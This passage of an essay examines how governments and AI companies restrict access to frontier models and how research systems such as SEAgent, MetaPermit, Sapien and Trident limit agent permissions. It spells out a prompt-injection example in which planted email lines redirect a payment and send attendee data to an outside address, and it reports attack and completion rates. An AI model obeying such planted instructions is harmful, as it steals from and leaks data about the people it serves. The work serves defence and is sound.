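Rasser wants Congress to build such deadlines into law. A new agency would have 72 hours to review an urgent claim. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to get the finding independently validated and put it in writing within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline, the order would lapse. The remedy would also depend on how serious the risk is. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and closer monitoring, while a moderate risk might call for narrower access and more logging. The agency would reserve emergency orders for acute threats.

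It is doubtful that anyone could judge a frontier model in 72 hours. The government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about 30 staff. Rasser replies that the agency would only have to check one specific claim against results it already had from pre-release testing. That seems workable for a case like Amazon's, which involved a few programs and a repeatable technique.

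Anthropic resolved the June case by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also wrongly blocks more routine coding requests. In the meantime, it might have limited the disruption by sending all of Fable's security requests to Opus 4.8, much as it did with nearly all biology requests at launch. But a request to fix some code looks like ordinary programming, so a filter broad enough to catch it would have interrupted a great many programmers, though they could still have used Fable for everything else.

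Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence. It is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion.

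If the government adopted a published scale, customers could reasonably guess which discoveries might make them lose access to a model. The companies drafting the scale would benefit from lenient scoring, so someone else should set the score that triggers a suspension.

### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day the government approved the first organisations for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was limiting access to GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request. About 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it. OpenAI didn't name them. It said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and didn't cross the company's own risk threshold, though it might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools.

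This restriction was much gentler than the one on Fable, because nobody lost a model they already relied on. It was a simple allow list of 20 names, and everyone else was refused. Project Glasswing had started similarly, but the developer chose its members. A hospital that wanted Sol in June had no published criteria to meet, and good standing in OpenAI's own programme didn't guarantee it a place.

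OpenAI complied but said this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default. It expected broader availability within weeks, and by 10 August it was offering Sol to the approved defenders in Daybreak Blue.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's announcement, argues that the voluntary order had become an involuntary licensing system in practice. Officials have described their role inconsistently. When Fable returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" it (quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). In July, a White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves AI releases.

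### Trusted partners since August

At the start of August, the administration finished the framework that the June order called for. It went through the framework with a group of technology companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports some leaked details of the framework. According to people briefed on it, the framework covers closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. The framework doesn't restrict open-weight models after their release, so it can't limit access to a model like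 GLM-5.3.

Less is public about how a customer becomes a trusted partner. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would now need explicit government approval. CNBC cited two unnamed people, one of whom said that decisions would go through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had just launched. The White House maintained that companies took part voluntarily. Anthropic's current rules are at least partly consistent with the report, because the company reviews every applicant for Specialized Access, its highest tier, with the government.

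The best evidence comes from a list of documents that the government has refused to release. The government had to give Protect Democracy the list, dated 30 October, to justify withholding them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it. One record is the seven-page framework. Another 28 are messages to AI developers, nearly all emails, naming the partners cleared to use a model before its release. The government says it derived these names from confidential customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House.

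The procedure therefore seems to start with the developer, which submits its customers' names and learns which of them are allowed to have the model. A hospital that wants to become a trusted partner probably has to persuade an AI company to submit its name first. If it never got access, it might not know whether the company had left it out or an official had rejected it.

Companies are still keen to join the programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be among the most sought-after in corporate America, although outsiders knew little about the programme. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, another law firm's guide, had warned that the choice of partners could matter as much as the models if it gave some firms capabilities that their competitors had to wait for. Protect Democracy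 adds that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to become partners. That would fit poorly with the order's aim of strengthening the country's defences.

### A fixed list with hidden rules

The partner list is fully static in form, but the people it affects have almost no way to predict it. Officials sent the 28 messages between 25 June and 17 September, an average of one every three days. Some messages may repeat earlier names, but the pace suggests that the list changed often or that officials drew up new lists for new models, and customers couldn't see why.

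A user can learn something about a classifier's secret threshold by sending a request, seeing whether it gets through and trying again with different wording. A company outside the trusted-partner programme gets no such feedback, since it may never receive a refusal, let alone a reason or a date on which to reapply.

Having tested a company's earlier models does not guarantee a foreign government access to new ones. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. In September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared new models with partners. It had been unclear since August whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners.

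More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the secret framework, Semafor reported. A month earlier, Semafor had reported in *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* that developers who weren't briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones.

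In its October letter, the government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the partners' names were confidential business information. It withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified material, though in August a White House official had described the document as unclassified. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

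Some of this could reasonably stay secret. An adversary who knew exactly which hacking skills trigger a review could build a model that stays just below the threshold, and thieves could use a public list of partners to choose which accounts to steal. Neither concern applies to how to apply, what kinds of evidence count, or the deadline for an answer. Anthropic publishes all three for its Red Team tier without revealing its members or its classifiers' thresholds. If the government did the same for trusted partners, a hospital could at least judge whether to apply.

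## Experiments with fixed and contextual permissions for AI agents

After an AI company gives a user access, someone still has to decide what the model may do on that user's behalf. An agent can use software tools to read email, search files or move money, and any of these actions can do damage. The agent may misread its task, or it may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or on a web page, which is called *prompt injection*. The model receives the user's instructions and emails as one stream of text, so it can mistake the attacker's text for an instruction from the user.

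Researchers can run the same agent through the same tasks under different permission rules, which is hard to do with real customers in emergencies. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with a tool that sends money. If the user asks her agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent should use the tool. If she asks for a summary of her inbox, using it would be theft. A fixed rule must either permit the tool, which allows the theft, or forbid it, which makes refunds impossible. Even a list of permitted tools written for the refund is too loose if it only names the tools, because the agent can then send any amount to any account. The agent learns the right account and amount only after it reads the transaction history.

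### One email with two planted lines

*Trident* (2026) works through a task useful for comparing designs. A user's manager, Jane, has forwarded a caterer's email about a staff event, with an invoice and a few requests. The user asks her agent to handle the requests in the email, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. An attacker has added a line to the email claiming that the caterer's bank details have changed, and another asking for the attendee list, including dietary and access needs, to be sent to an outside address. A careful human assistant would pay the caterer's usual account and ignore both lines.

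### Rules written in advance

SEAgent, which Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, relies on fixed labels. Before the agent runs, someone labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output might be private or contain an attacker's text. SEAgent then tracks how information flows between tools and compares each path with a short list of rules. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive action that follows from unchecked outside information.

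That rule would stop the payment to the attacker, but it would probably also stop the legitimate payment, because both start from an outside email and use the same tool. An administrator could add a condition on the account number, or have SEAgent prompt the user instead of blocking the payment, but she would have to foresee the need.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.8% against an earlier defence called IsolateGPT, and never against SEAgent. The researchers measured usefulness separately on API-Bank, where SEAgent made about as many correct tool calls as the unprotected agent and took about as long, roughly 9 to 13 seconds per task. These results don't show how much useful work SEAgent allows when a task requires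 acting on outside text, as the caterer's task does.

SEAgent wrongly flagged only two API-Bank tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would have prevented these mistakes. But it would also have removed the protection, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. A single fixed label can't show that a site may be a good enough source of facts for a task but still a dangerous source of instructions.

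### Rules written for each task

A language model can instead write a new policy for every task. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026) compares several such systems. One, Conseca, writes its policy from the user's request and other trusted information, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have changed. For the caterer's email, Conseca could allow the agent to read Jane's message, make a payment and reply to her. But the request doesn't name the caterer's account. If the policy allows payments to any account, the agent could pay the attacker, and if it forbids payments, the agent can't finish the task. *MetaPermit* cites a 60% completion rate for Conseca on 20 Linux tasks.

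Progent also starts from the request, but its model can revise the policy as tool results arrive. After reading the email, the model could add permission to pay the caterer, but the same email contains the attacker's account number, so the model may permit payment to that account. Progent asks the user to approve any expansion, which protects her only if she notices that the account is wrong. According to figures that Ma and colleagues cite, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

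### Using a model for facts and a rule for the verdict

MetaPermit limits the model to answering five questions about each tool call: whether the user asked for an action, whether her goal is clear, whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves her goal, and whether details such as the recipient fit her request. A fixed policy, the same for every task, then decides whether to permit the call. It permits a call only if the user wants an action and has an intelligible goal, the tool serves that goal, and the details fit. The call must also be low-risk, unless the goal is completely clear and the tool is necessary.

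On the caterer's task, MetaPermit depends almost entirely on the fifth question. Sending money serves the goal whichever account receives it, so the model has to recognise that the attacker's account doesn't fit the request. The user never mentioned the caterer's real account either. MetaPermit instructs the model to reject a detail that appears only in outside content unless the task needs it, and the model could wrongly reject the caterer's account or accept the attacker's.

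Sapien has a model write a policy for each task, as Conseca does, but the policy can specify an order of steps and compare later actions with earlier results. For example, a policy might allow a payment only after the agent has looked up the vendor, and only to the account in the vendor's record. If the request leaves the details to an outside document, Sapien can wait until the agent fetches it before writing the missing part of the policy. This is risky with the caterer's email, because the attacker's lines could become part of the new policy.

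Trident divides the work among three models. The first writes the policy from the user's request before the other two start. The second, a planner, chooses actions but never reads the email, and the third reads the email but can't use any tools. An ordinary program checks everything they produce.

In the worked example, the company's administrator has already limited payments to $5,000 and to three vendors on file. The policy model selects a payment rule with a blank for the account number. The reading model then determines for the planner whether the email contains an invoice and which vendor sent it. The program passes on the invoice amount in sealed form, so the planner can use it without seeing it. When the agent looks up the vendor in the company's records, the program fills in the account number and allows one payment. The program rejects the attacker's account number because it comes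 from the email rather than those records. It also blocks sending the attendee list because the outside address isn't an approved recipient. The attacker can still raise the amount on the invoice, up to the $5,000 limit, but the money would go to a vendor on file.

*Trident* also puts a number on how far an email can influence the planner. An answer with k possible values carries log₂ k bits. The yes-or-no question therefore carries 1 bit and the choice of vendor about 1.58. If the email can reveal B bits in total, including signals such as whether an action failed, then:

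number of courses of action an attacker can choose between ≤ 2^B

The two questions together allow at most six combinations of answers. Longer tasks reveal much more. A limit of 24 bits, about what the lighter test runs used, allows nearly 17 million combinations. *Trident* reports that its limits never took effect in the main tests, so the results below come from the policies, the user's review and hiding the text.

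### How the designs performed

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, then checking whether the policy left any way to achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write a list of permitted tool names for each task, as a stand-in for designs like Conseca. They ran the test with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

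| Attacks the policy ruled out | List of tool names | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range across four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks and more than 600 tools, and its attacks misuse tools that the task needs. In one, the agent has to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wants to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent is permitted to write the file, and only the file's content is wrong. More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out, on either benchmark, were of this kind.

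Sapien only slightly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. The agent finished between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model, and the drop on Toolathlon was no more than 4%. The simpler list was looser than Sapien but did worse on Toolathlon, because the model writing it often left out a risky tool. On an AgentDojo task, for example, the model withheld email from an agent that later found one of its to-do items required a reply. The list was too loose for some tasks and too tight for others, as expected from the refund example. However, Sapien was slower, taking an average of 679 seconds per Toolathlon task, compared with 577 for the list and 548 with no policy. On AgentDojo, whose tasks are short, an agent took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 without restrictions.

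Ma and colleagues ran real attacks against MetaPermit on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn. AgentDyn's 60 tasks are more open-ended and sometimes require the agent to follow useful instructions from third parties. They compared MetaPermit with CaMeL, which plans before reading untrusted data, and IPIGuard, which confines the agent to a planned sequence of tools. Their headline averages combine the two benchmarks, which obscures a large difference, so the table shows each benchmark separately, using the suite results for the model Qwen3-235B.

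| | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.5% | 64.7% | 35.0% | 58.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.6% | 67.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| IPIGuard | 3.8% | 62.4% | 2.1% | 7.3% |
| MetaPermit | 0% | 71.2% | 0% | 14.5% |

MetaPermit stopped every attack on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. On AgentDojo, the agent also completed more tasks than it did unprotected, probably because the attacks no longer distracted it. On AgentDyn, it completed about three quarters fewer tasks. With a second model, MiniMax-M2.7, the drop on AgentDyn was smaller, from 47.2% of tasks completed to 27.6%. MetaPermit is therefore a good defence when the user has spelled out the task, but it makes the agent fail many more of the tasks she leaves open. Ma and colleagues don't report what the extra model calls cost, but they name lower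 delay and cost as aims for future work.

*Trident* tested its design on AgentDojo and on ReplanInject, a new set of 45 tasks, nearly all of which leave part of the plan to an outside document. It used older or smaller models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B) because the latest ones resist standard attacks even without a defence. The table gives the range across models on ReplanInject when the user approves every request the system makes.

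| | Attacks succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12.9–68.1% | 20.2–68.1% |
| Progent | 7.0–41.8% | 33.9–68.7% |
| CaMeL (two models) | 0% | 8.8–9.8% |
| FIDES with approvals (two models) | 6.0–6.5% | 36.6–75.2% |
| Trident | 3.4–4.8% | 54.2–74.2% |

FIDES labels data by how much the system can trust it and hides untrusted text from the planner. With Sonnet 4.5, it completed 75.2% of tasks, compared with 64.4% for Trident. Progent did much worse here than on AgentDojo because an attacker's text could cause its model to widen the policy. On AgentDojo, attacks on Trident succeeded at most 0.1% of the time. The agent completed between 64.0% and 84.4% of its tasks under attack, which was close to Progent's results with three of the four models and well above them with gpt-oss-120b. Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24 per ReplanInject run, compared with $0.01 to $0.10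 for Progent and at most about $0.05 for an unprotected agent.

No attack on Trident succeeded on ReplanInject if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but that is a best case. Only 6% to 9% of the requests in attacked runs showed such an action, so a user would see at least ten harmless requests for every harmful one, and far more in ordinary use. Norwegian clinicians came to use their emergency override routinely, and users who keep approving harmless requests may similarly start to approve requests out of habit.

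### The same request, a different answer

Fixed rules such as SEAgent's always give the same answer for the same labels and path, but a language model may not. Ma and colleagues sent 50 permission requests to MiniMax-M2.7, 20 times each, with identical inputs. When the model gave the verdict directly, its verdict was the same all 20 times for 16 of the requests. With MetaPermit, this rose to 21 requests.

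Ma and colleagues describe this as 31% more consistent, which is correct as a relative figure, but 29 of the 50 requests still received at least one different verdict. The fixed policy made the final step predictable, but the model's answers still varied. All five answers stayed the same for only three requests. For another 18, the answers varied but led to the same verdict.

This matters for widely used products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which, according to Ma and colleagues, combine coarse permission rules with a model's judgement of individual actions. The direct verdicts in the experiment are a rough guide to that judgement, although they came from another company's model with a short set of instructions. Users can predict what a written rule will do, but they may not be able to rely on the model to allow a command that it allowed yesterday.

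Inconsistency also gives an attacker a reason to try again. If a system wrongly permits a harmful call one time in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. MetaPermit seemed more resistant when Ma and colleagues tested it with 95 harmful calls, accompanied by planted text that contained the rules and instructions on which answers the model should give. The text changed the model's answer about risk for 16.8% of the calls, but the policy permitted none of the 95. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

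### What a proof of undecidability rules out

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, argue that fixed permissions cannot govern agents even in principle. An agent with permission to read email can use that permission either to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. They also offer a proof that no checker can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break its permissions.

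The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops on w. If a perfect safety checker existed, we could use it to check an agent that simulates M on w and deletes the whole system if and only if M stops. The checker would have to classify this agent as unsafe exactly when M stops, so it would solve the halting problem. Therefore, no such checker can exist.

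The proof is sound, but it concerns prediction, which access control doesn't always need. A fixed rule against deleting the system would block this agent whether or not M halts. Real agents also run for a limited number of steps. Ma and colleagues, for example, stopped theirs after 15 rounds of tool use. Anyone can run a program for a fixed number of steps to see what it does, although nobody could test every email the agent might receive.

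Shi and colleagues extend the argument to rules that take context into account. An agent that lists some files may be preparing to delete them, so a system judging the first step would have to foresee the rest. They add that telling a planted instruction from a genuine one is also undecidable, by Rice's theorem, which generalises the halting result to other questions about what programs compute. This second argument is weaker, because Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, whereas a company has to judge one agent reading one email and can check again before each step. If the company can't tell whether the user wants to pay the caterer's new account, that is usually because the user hasn't told it.

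The argument also puts no useful limit on error rates. It rules out a filter that never makes a mistake on any possible agent, but it allows for one that errs once in a million requests as well as one that errs half the time. Shi and colleagues apply it to both fixed and adaptive rules, so it gives no reason to prefer adaptive ones. Only experiments can show which kind of rule makes fewer mistakes on real tasks.

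Shi and colleagues propose dividing a trust score by a risk score and permitting an action if the result is high enough. In one example, hidden text on a web page tells an agent to transfer money. They assign a trust of 0.027 and a risk of 1, and the resulting ratio of 0.027 is far below the threshold of 1.5, so the system warns the user. But if trust can't exceed 1, as in their examples, no transfer with a risk of 1 can reach the threshold, and the user would get the same warning about a payment she had dictated herself. They chose the scores by hand, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't measure how often it is right.

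Ji and colleagues, by contrast, defend fixed labels. They concede that SEAgent's labels can't change while an agent is running, but argue that this makes its decisions deterministic and auditable, which matters most where safety is critical. An auditor can reproduce any decision from the label, the path and the rule. This is an advantage over a model's unexplained decision, and MetaPermit shares part of it by recording the five answers and the rule it applied. But fixed labels also make mistakes repeatable, so the Wikipedia label would block the same appointment every time until someone changed it.

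### From software agents to people

These experiments treat the user as trusted and everyone else as a possible threat. *Trident* assumes that the user's direct instructions are honest, and Tiffany and colleagues leave harmful requests to other safeguards. If a criminal asked his agent to write an exploit, Sapien would write a policy allowing it. The results therefore don't help an AI company decide whether an unknown user works for a hospital or plans to extort one.

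Fixed permissions are more useful for limiting what an approved team's agent can do. Hugging Face's responders used agents to read thousands of an intruder's commands, and an intruder who expected this could plant instructions in the log. If a hospital's agent can reach only the log and a registered test system, planted instructions can't make it attack a live system. A fixed limit works well in this case because the hospital knows the boundary in advance and nobody has to judge anyone's intentions.

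A wrongful block hinders a person more than it hinders an agent. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of Sapien's blocks with a single retry, and each new attempt took about 7 to 11 seconds. On AgentDojo, only 31% of blocked calls led to a permitted one. The others usually didn't because the task offered no other route. A hospital that needs to validate an exploit is closer to the AgentDojo case, and its next attempt may be an application that takes days.

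Explaining a refusal probably helps people as well as agents. In 70 cases where MetaPermit blocked something, agents given the reason completed 60% of their tasks, compared with 50% for agents given no message. The difference is only seven tasks, but the agents given a reason also hit fewer repeated blocks.

Withdrawing access may be harder with agents than with people. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's work can outlast the approval it started under. A message may already be queued, a second agent may continue a task it received earlier, and a stored copy of a document may remain after the agent has lost access to the original. If an AI company suspends a hospital's account because a thief is using it, the company also has to find and cancel whatever the thief's agents have started.
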